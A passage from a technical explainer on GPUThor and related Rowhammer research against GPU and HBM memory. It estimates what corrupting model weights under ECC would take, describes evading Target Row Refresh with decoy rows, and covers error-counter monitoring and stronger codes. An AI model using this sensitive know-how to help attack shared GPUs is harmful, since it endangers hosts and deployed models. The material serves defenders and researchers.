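| Control of the host with the IOMMU off | yes | yes |
| Control of the host with the IOMMU on | yes | not shown |

The IOMMU therefore blocks the common route but not the rare one, which requires three flips in one place. A driver that stopped all programs at once would also eliminate the 10-millisecond window, but the paper does not address whether the hardware allows that.

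The demonstrations assume conditions that favour the attacker. Only the attacker was using the card, which made the driver's placement of page tables predictable. The attack through uncorrectable errors also assumes that another leak has revealed where the operating system keeps the record of the program's privileges.

### What it would take to corrupt weights

The GPUThor paper does not include an attack on a neural network with ECC on, but its measurements allow a rough estimate of how hard that would be.

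Two flips in one codeword of weights would do little more than cause a crash. The damaged values remain readable for 10 milliseconds, but a large model takes longer than that to produce one token. Reading 30 GB of weights in 10 milliseconds would require 3 terabytes per second, several times the A6000's memory bandwidth. After the reset, the server loads clean weights.

Silent damage needs three flips in one word, so the attacker would first have to find a word with three weak cells. An A6000 has an estimated three such words, and at one bank a day, finding one would take about 140 days on average. On the A5000, with two such words in four banks, it would take about two days if ECC behaves the same way on that card, which nobody has tested.

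The stored weights must also have the right values. A weak cell can lose only one of the two bit values, so with random data each of the three cells has about an even chance of flipping. The possible results, assuming a code over 16 bytes, are:

| Cells that flip | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | nothing happens |
| One | 3 in 8 | the card repairs the weight |
| Two | 3 in 8 | the card crashes |
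| Three | 1 in 8 | up to four wrong bits, no warning |

A 16-byte word holds eight FP16 weights. If the four wrong bits fall at random, there is about a 23% chance that at least one is a top exponent bit. About one attempt in 35 therefore does serious damage, and an attacker who cannot see the weights would crash the card about 13 times for every success. An attacker who has a copy of a public model can do much better by choosing a piece of it whose bits match the weak cells, if they can get that piece into the right place in memory. In INT8 weights, even a successful corruption would usually do little harm.

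Attacking the page tables is easier than attacking the weights directly, because the attacker needs only one suitable place on the card, and it doesn't have to be under the weights. With one usable silent corruption, the attacker can overwrite any weight on the card with ordinary writes, as in GPUBreach. With only the 10-millisecond window, an attacker would lose the card's contents but could still use administrator rights on the host to change the model file before the server reloads it. Neither outcome has been demonstrated with ECC on. The published attack also assumes a card with no other user, which is realistic when the attacker is untrusted code on the same machine as the model.

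A checksum of the weights would reveal silent corruption. The card does not record where it made a correction, so an operator would have to check the whole model after each correction. Each check would read every weight once, which takes about as much memory traffic as producing one token.

### NVIDIA's notice of August 2026

Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and later to Google, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA asked them to keep it private until 25 August. The company published a new security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web.

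The new advice is noticeably more cautious than that of July 2025, when NVIDIA cited research showing that system-level ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as The Hacker News quotes it. OSG (2026), in its bulletin to research-computing sites, lists the new recommendations:

- Turn on system-level ECC on every GPU that supports it.
- Turn on the IOMMU and check that it really restricts the GPU.
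- Use data-centre products where security matters more.
- Watch for corrected and uncorrectable errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows.
- Review which users share a GPU and how their work is separated.

OSG adds that sites should not rely on ECC alone, and that a driver update cannot fully fix a hardware fault. It also relays NVIDIA's advice that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That holds for the attack through uncorrectable errors, but the silent corruption led to control of the host even with the IOMMU on, so the IOMMU limits the route without fully blocking it.

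ECC is still worth having on these cards. The full takeover takes about a minute without it, but with ECC on, the team needed four days of preparation on a card where they happened to find one silent corruption. Some people who rent cards cannot enable ECC, and Lin and colleagues separately notified the provider that had it off on the other three cards.

### Watching the error counters

The four days of preparation give an operator time to notice the attack, because the card counts each flip it corrects. A healthy card should rarely correct errors, so a sudden series of corrections is a strong warning. Lin and colleagues recommend monitoring this count and the number of replaced rows, but they name two weaknesses in this approach.

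The count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising. GPUThor found about 1,500 weak cells an hour on the A6000 with ECC off. If each causes at least one correction when ECC is on, the count could stall within two or three hours, long before a four-day search ends. An operator who checks it weekly might see a large number but could not tell whether the attack is still going on. A useful alarm has to respond to the first few corrections within an hour, and somebody has to save timestamped readings elsewhere.

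Row replacement responds only to uncorrectable errors. A careful attacker avoids causing these during the search, and a silent corruption does not produce one. The counter records the silent corruption as another successful correction.

Attackers can use the same information. Any user can read the count, and the A6000 also reveals corrections through timing. Unlike in server memory, a read that needs correction takes no longer than any other, but when the card reports the correction to the driver, the attacker's program takes 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Hiding the counter from ordinary users would therefore not be enough. Sending the reports in batches at fixed times might remove the timing signal, although nobody seems to have tried it, and it would also delay the operator's warning.

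Uncorrectable errors are easier to investigate because the driver writes their byte locations to the system log. Ordinary wear would be an unlikely explanation if a card with no previous uncorrectable errors had several in different rows within a day.

### Stronger codes and newer memory

Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction for future GPUs, such as the Chipkill codes used in server memory, but warn that it could take more memory and bandwidth. A standard code that corrects two flips in 32 bytes and detects three needs 19 check bits, only three more than these cards store now. It would correct every pair and detect every triple in the published counts. But by the density estimate, about half of all cards with the A5000's density would still have a 32-byte block with four weak cells. The number of such blocks grows with the fourth power of the density, so another tenfold increase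 in flips would put thousands of them on each card.

Defences that prevent the flips do not depend on this race. The team names activation counting, refresh management and row tracking in the memory controller, and hardware integrity checks that would detect changed data however many bits had flipped. According to Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, refresh management is already part of the GDDR6 standard, so it may not require a new type of memory. As in DDR5, it would still work only if the sampler recorded the right rows.

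GPUThor caused no flips in the 1 GB of memory tested on each of these cards: a laptop RTX 3080, an A10, an RTX 4090, an A30 with stacked memory, and several workstation and server cards of the newer Ada generation. The A10 and the laptop 3080 use the same processor families as the vulnerable cards, so the difference probably lies in the memory chips or their settings. Lin and colleagues suggest a different form of Target Row Refresh, and note that some chips with GDDR6X, the faster memory in the RTX 4090, use refresh management. They do not claim that these cards are safe. The A6000 had also appeared to have only a handful of weak cells when tested with GPUHammer's weaker pattern.

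The team plans to release the attack code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web. Owners will then be able to test their cards, and attackers will no longer have to work out the method themselves.

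## Data-centre accelerators with stacked memory

GPUThor defeated ECC on a workstation card with GDDR6, but the largest models mostly run on data-centre accelerators such as NVIDIA's A100, H100 and B200, which store the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). No one seems to have published a Rowhammer flip on one of these accelerators. Laboratory tests found standalone HBM2 chips about as easy to hammer as GDDR6, so the lack of published flips needs an explanation other than more resistant memory chips.

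### Check bits that cost no capacity

HBM2 has eight check bits for every 64 data bits, the same ratio as a server memory module. The check bits have their own cells and wires and are not counted in the advertised capacity. Unlike on the A6000, turning on ECC takes no capacity or bandwidth from programs, so the owner of an HBM accelerator has little reason to leave it off.

HBM3, the memory in the H100, adds on-die ECC, and the processor then uses its own code to check the data it receives. Lin and colleagues note in the GPUThor paper that on-die ECC in HBM3, as in DDR5, makes errors less visible and that several flips in one codeword can still defeat it.

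### What an accelerator does after an uncorrectable error

On an A6000, one uncorrectable error stops every program and forces a reset. NVIDIA built a more gradual response into its data-centre chips, starting with the A100:

1. Error containment ends the program that used the bad data and lets the others continue.
2. Dynamic page offlining takes the affected page out of use, so the driver does not give it to another program.
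3. Row remapping replaces the faulty row with a spare at the next reset.
4. On some Blackwell accelerators, a feature called RAS Repair replaces a whole memory channel if row remapping keeps failing in one bank.

Workstation cards have only the third of these, according to NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs*. Some Hopper accelerators, the H100's generation, have a different last resort. The diagnostic tool that a technician runs before returning a faulty card can blow fuses to permanently disable a bad HBM3 channel, and the card then goes back into service. NVIDIA warns that this changes the hardware measurements customers use to verify a card remotely. Older drivers report a mismatch, which can be mistaken for tampering.

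These features make it harder to take down a shared accelerator, but they may do little to protect the model. If an attacker flips two bits in a codeword of someone else's weights, the model server reads the bad data, so containment would end the model server and leave the attacker's program running. Spare rows can also run out, as they did in one bank of the A6000, and NVIDIA treats a card as defective after 512 uncorrectable errors across all its memory. Lin and colleagues expect RAS Repair to slow such an attack but not prevent it.

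Uncorrectable errors are rare enough in normal use to serve as a warning. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), a field study of A100 and H100 accelerators, found an average of 8.5 million hours between uncorrectable errors for each gigabyte of HBM3, and 11.3 million for HBM2e. At the HBM3 rate, an accelerator with 96 GB would have about one every ten years, and a cluster of 1,000 would have about two a week. GPUThor caused one uncorrectable error an hour on a single A6000. Several errors on one accelerator in a day would therefore point to a failing chip or an attack.

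### Hammering HBM2 chips in the laboratory

Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) tested one chip, a whole stack of dies, in *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*, and then six in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023). The chips were mounted on boards with a programmable memory controller, not on accelerators. The team turned off ECC and refresh, which also disabled Target Row Refresh, and hammered the rows on both sides of each victim row. The main tests finished within the 32-millisecond refresh window, so ordinary leakage could not have caused the flips.

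Every row they tested had flips. The weakest row in each chip needed between 14,531 and 18,087 activations of each neighbour, while the weakest cell found on the A6000 needed about 12,300. (The two papers disagree on which chip had the minimum of 14,531, but this hardly affects the comparison.)

The tests also activated each neighbouring row about 260,000 times, which nearly fills a refresh window, with nothing protecting the cells. Under the worst data pattern, 0.8% to 1.3% of the cells in an average row flipped. In the worst row, 247 of 8,192 bits flipped. The A5000, the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, had flips in about 0.004% of its cells, but unlike the laboratory tests, that attack had to get past Target Row Refresh.

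Vulnerability varied within each chip. In one, the worst channel had twice as many flips as the best. Channels fell into pairs with similar results, probably because each pair shares a die. The worst pair differed from chip to chip. The last 832 rows of each bank and another 832 in the middle had far fewer flips than the rest.

An operator could in principle put the most sensitive weights in the stronger rows, but those rows make up only a tenth of each bank. An attacker benefits more, because starting with the most vulnerable channel shortens the search for weak cells.

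Repeated measurements of the same row also gave different thresholds. Over 50 runs, the highest threshold was less than 1.09 times the lowest for 90% of rows, but 2.23 times the lowest for one row. A defence that refreshes neighbouring rows after a fixed number of activations therefore needs a margin below even a carefully measured threshold.

### Rows that stay open longer

Olgun and colleagues also tested RowPress, in which an aggressor row stays open longer on each activation. The table gives the number of times each neighbour was activated to cause the first flip in a sample of rows. The last column uses the row times and activation counts to estimate how long the first flip would take in the average row.

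| Time the row stays open | Average activations | Fewest activations | Time for the average row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 nanoseconds (the minimum) | 83,689 | 29,183 | about 7 ms |
| 3.9 microseconds (one refresh interval) | 1,519 | 335 | about 12 ms |
| 35.1 microseconds (the longest the standard allows) | 376 | 123 | about 26 ms |
| 16 milliseconds (not allowed in normal use) | 1 | 1 | 32 ms |

Keeping rows open lets the attack escape defences that count activations, though it does not make the attack faster. A defence triggered by 10,000 activations would not be triggered by 376. Closing rows sooner would prevent this, but the controller reads a long run of weights faster if it keeps each row open until it has read the whole row. The team estimates that reading a whole row takes at least 128 nanoseconds, about four times the minimum time a row must stay open.

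### Too many flips for SECDED

The team counted the flips in each 64-bit word of one chip. Of about 18 million words, 974,935, or 5.4%, had three or more flips, and some had as many as 16. Most words with any flip had more than one. Like the 2014 study, the paper slightly overstates the limit of SECDED by saying that it would not detect the words with three or more flips. Even so, hundreds of thousands of words could have returned wrong data silently.

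Much stronger codes would need far more memory. Olgun and colleagues calculate that a code with three check bits for every four data bits could correct even a word with 16 flips, but only if no group of seven bits contained more than one flip, and it would add 75% to the memory. Chipkill-style codes are also unsuitable because hammering spreads flips too widely, as it does in server memory.

These counts are for a chip with its defences off. They show what could happen if an attacker got past Target Row Refresh at nearly full speed, so the strength of that defence matters a great deal.

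### The hidden refresh defence

The HBM2 standard describes a Target Row Refresh mode that the memory controller can switch on. Researchers found that one of the chips they tested also had an undocumented version that works without being switched on. To detect it, they used rows that lose data after a known time without refresh. They left such a row unrefreshed for half that time, activated its neighbour, sent one refresh command and waited for the other half. If the data survived, the chip must have refreshed the row early.

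The hidden defence acts on every 17th refresh command, and it refreshes both neighbours of a suspected aggressor. It suspects a row for one of two reasons:

- The row is the first that the controller activates after the previous protective refresh.
- The row receives more than half of all activations between two refresh commands.

The chip's protection acts on every 17th refresh command, which is often enough. An attacker can make only about 1,300 activations in between, less than a tenth of the number needed to flip a bit in the weakest row. The weakness is in how the chip identifies aggressor rows. An attacker who hammers a victim row from both sides can evade detection by keeping each aggressor below half of the activations and activating a decoy row first.

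With refresh running normally and ECC still off, the team used these gaps to flip bits across a whole bank. Each aggressor row got up to 34 activations per refresh interval, or about 279,000 per refresh window, 19 times the number needed to flip a bit in the weakest row. Target Row Refresh on this chip was therefore no better than the versions in DDR4. The team tested only one of its six chips this way, and other HBM chips may have a better sampler.

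### Why the accelerators have not flipped

Lin and colleagues hammered two accelerators with stacked memory, an A100 with HBM2e and an A30, which is smaller, has HBM2 and belongs to the same processor family. They found no flips on either card. They suggest that these cards use a different form of Target Row Refresh or are not vulnerable.

The laboratory results make the first explanation more likely, at least for HBM2. GPUThor's patterns rely on the 72-interval cycle of the sampler in GDDR6, while the HBM2 chip tested in the laboratory used a 17-interval cycle. A pattern timed for the wrong cycle could fail even on a very fragile chip. DDR5 similarly resisted older patterns until Phoenix. But an ordinary program on an accelerator has much less control over memory than a programmable memory controller, and no one has shown that such a program can hammer HBM effectively.

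According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA said in an August 2026 notice that the same patterns produced no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested. It is unclear which HBM2e test this refers to. The GPUThor paper lists only an HBM2 card, and the earlier A100 test used GPUHammer's much weaker pattern. No published test seems to cover HBM3 or HBM3e, the memory in the H100 and B200.

Some press reports overstate the evidence that the A100 is vulnerable. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l'attacco che aggira l'ECC delle GPU NVIDIA*, an Italian news report, says that the attack remains feasible on the A100, and The Next Web relays a similar claim. The claim probably comes from a passage about error containment in the GPUThor paper. Lin and colleagues write that server accelerators still rely on SECDED-level ECC, so silent corruption from "our triple-bit flips" would still allow an attacker to take over the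 machine. This describes what the A100's ECC could not stop if somebody flipped three bits in one codeword, but neither paper reports even one flip on an A100.

NVIDIA's advice to use data-centre products where security matters more is therefore reasonable for now. HBM accelerators have ECC without the usual overhead, better error recovery and, in many cases, separate memory channels for each customer. But the tests that found no flips were small, covered two accelerators and used patterns designed for other memory.

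### Longer codewords for model memory

Several researchers have designed stronger codes for the memory that holds models, mainly to save money. HBM is expensive, partly because manufacturers reject chips with too many weak cells. *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (2025) proposes accepting less reliable chips and correcting more errors in the memory controller, using longer codewords with the same proportion of check bits.

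A textbook calculation shows why length helps. Suppose that one bit in 1,000 is wrong at random, and compare two ways of protecting 64 bytes of data with 64 check bits:

| Code | Flips it can correct | Chance that 64 bytes contain an error it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Eight SECDED codewords of 72 bits | one in each codeword | about 1 in 50 |
| One codeword of 576 bits (a BCH code, a standard family that corrects several errors) | any six | about 1 in 400,000 |

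The eight short codewords waste correction capacity, because two flips in one of them cannot be corrected even if the other seven have none. The long codeword can use its check bits wherever the flips fall.

Longer codewords make small accesses slower. To check 32 bytes, the controller has to read the whole codeword, and to change 32 bytes, it has to update check bits that cover the whole codeword. Long codewords suit weights because inference reads them in long runs and almost never writes them. They are less suited to the working data that a language model stores for each conversation, because the model keeps adding small pieces to it.

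*Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (Xie, 2025) describes REACH, a design that handles small writes without reading the whole codeword. Its long-range check bits are linear, so the controller can compute check bits for the difference between old and new data and combine them with the stored ones. REACH keeps the standard 32-byte transfers and needs no change to the HBM connection. On three language models with 8,000 tokens of context, it ran at about 79% of the speed of ordinary on-die ECC when there were no errors. Its speed stayed nearly constant up to one wrong bit in 1,000, an error rate about a thousand times higher than on-die ECC can tolerate.

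A loss of about a fifth of the speed is at least twice the loss that ECC causes in machine-learning programs on the A6000. An owner would accept it for cheaper memory, but it would be a lot of speed to give up for protection against Rowhammer alone.

### Random faults and chosen faults

The average density of flips over the whole memory is the wrong measure for an attack, because hammering concentrates flips in the rows beside the aggressors. Xie's limit of one wrong bit in 1,000 is about 20 times the density of flips on the A5000 under GPUThor, but in the worst row of the HBM2 tests 3% of the bits flipped, 30 times the limit. If an average of 1% of bits flipped, the 576-bit code in the table would fail on about a third of all 64-byte blocks.

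A longer code would still improve security, because it rarely fails silently. SECDED miscorrects more than half of all triple flips in a 72-bit codeword, as if they were single flips. If larger errors are spread evenly over the possible check results, the 576-bit code would miscorrect only about one in 23,000 and report the rest. An attacker would need at least seven flips in particular positions to get wrong data through. Most attacks on the weights would then end in a crash and a reload.

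This advantage shrinks if the operator relies on the code to use chips with more faulty cells. Those cells take up some of the six corrections, so an attacker needs fewer flips to exceed the limit. Cojocar and colleagues raised the same objection to refreshing server memory less often. Neither HBM proposal includes a test of its code against an attacker who chooses which rows to hammer.

### Protecting only some of the bits

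REACH has an optional mode that protects only critical parts of each number, such as the exponents of BF16 weights. The exponent takes up 8 of the 16 bits, so protecting it alone roughly halves the data that the strong code has to cover. This mode suits random faults because errors in the low bits of a weight hardly change a model's answers.

An attacker would aim at whatever the mode leaves out, such as the sign bits. Flipping a sign keeps a weight within its layer's normal range, and Guo and colleagues found that a single well-chosen flip can ruin a language model without moving the weight out of that range. It is an open question whether sign flips alone are enough to ruin a model. Page tables would need full protection in any case, because every bit of an address matters.

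Another approach stores check bits inside the weights. Guan and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for image classifiers with 8-bit weights. In an 8-bit integer between −64 and 63, the top two bits are always equal, so one of them is redundant. If training keeps seven of every eight weights in that range, each group of 64 bits has seven spare bits. A SECDED code with seven check bits can cover up to 64 bits, including the check bits, so the spare bits are enough. The scheme takes no extra memory, but the network needs retraining, and the hardware has to restore the missing bits before it uses a weight.

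The same arithmetic works for 16-bit floating-point weights. In both FP16 and BF16, the top exponent bit is 0 for any weight with a magnitude below 2. Eight such weights take up 128 bits, eight of them spare, and 128 bits is the maximum length of a SECDED code with eight check bits. Hardware would always restore the top exponent bit as 0, so a flip in that position could not make a weight enormous even if the code failed. This is only a calculation, and the few weights with a magnitude of 2 or more would need separate treatment.

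Guan and colleagues designed their scheme for random memory faults, and it should protect against an attacker about as well as ordinary SECDED. HBM accelerators already have SECDED without losing any capacity, so the scheme would at most add a second layer of protection there. It is more useful on devices without ECC, such as gaming cards and phones. The scheme does not cover the small groups of high-precision numbers that CoarseHammer attacks, so an operator would have to protect those with ordinary check bits or several copies.
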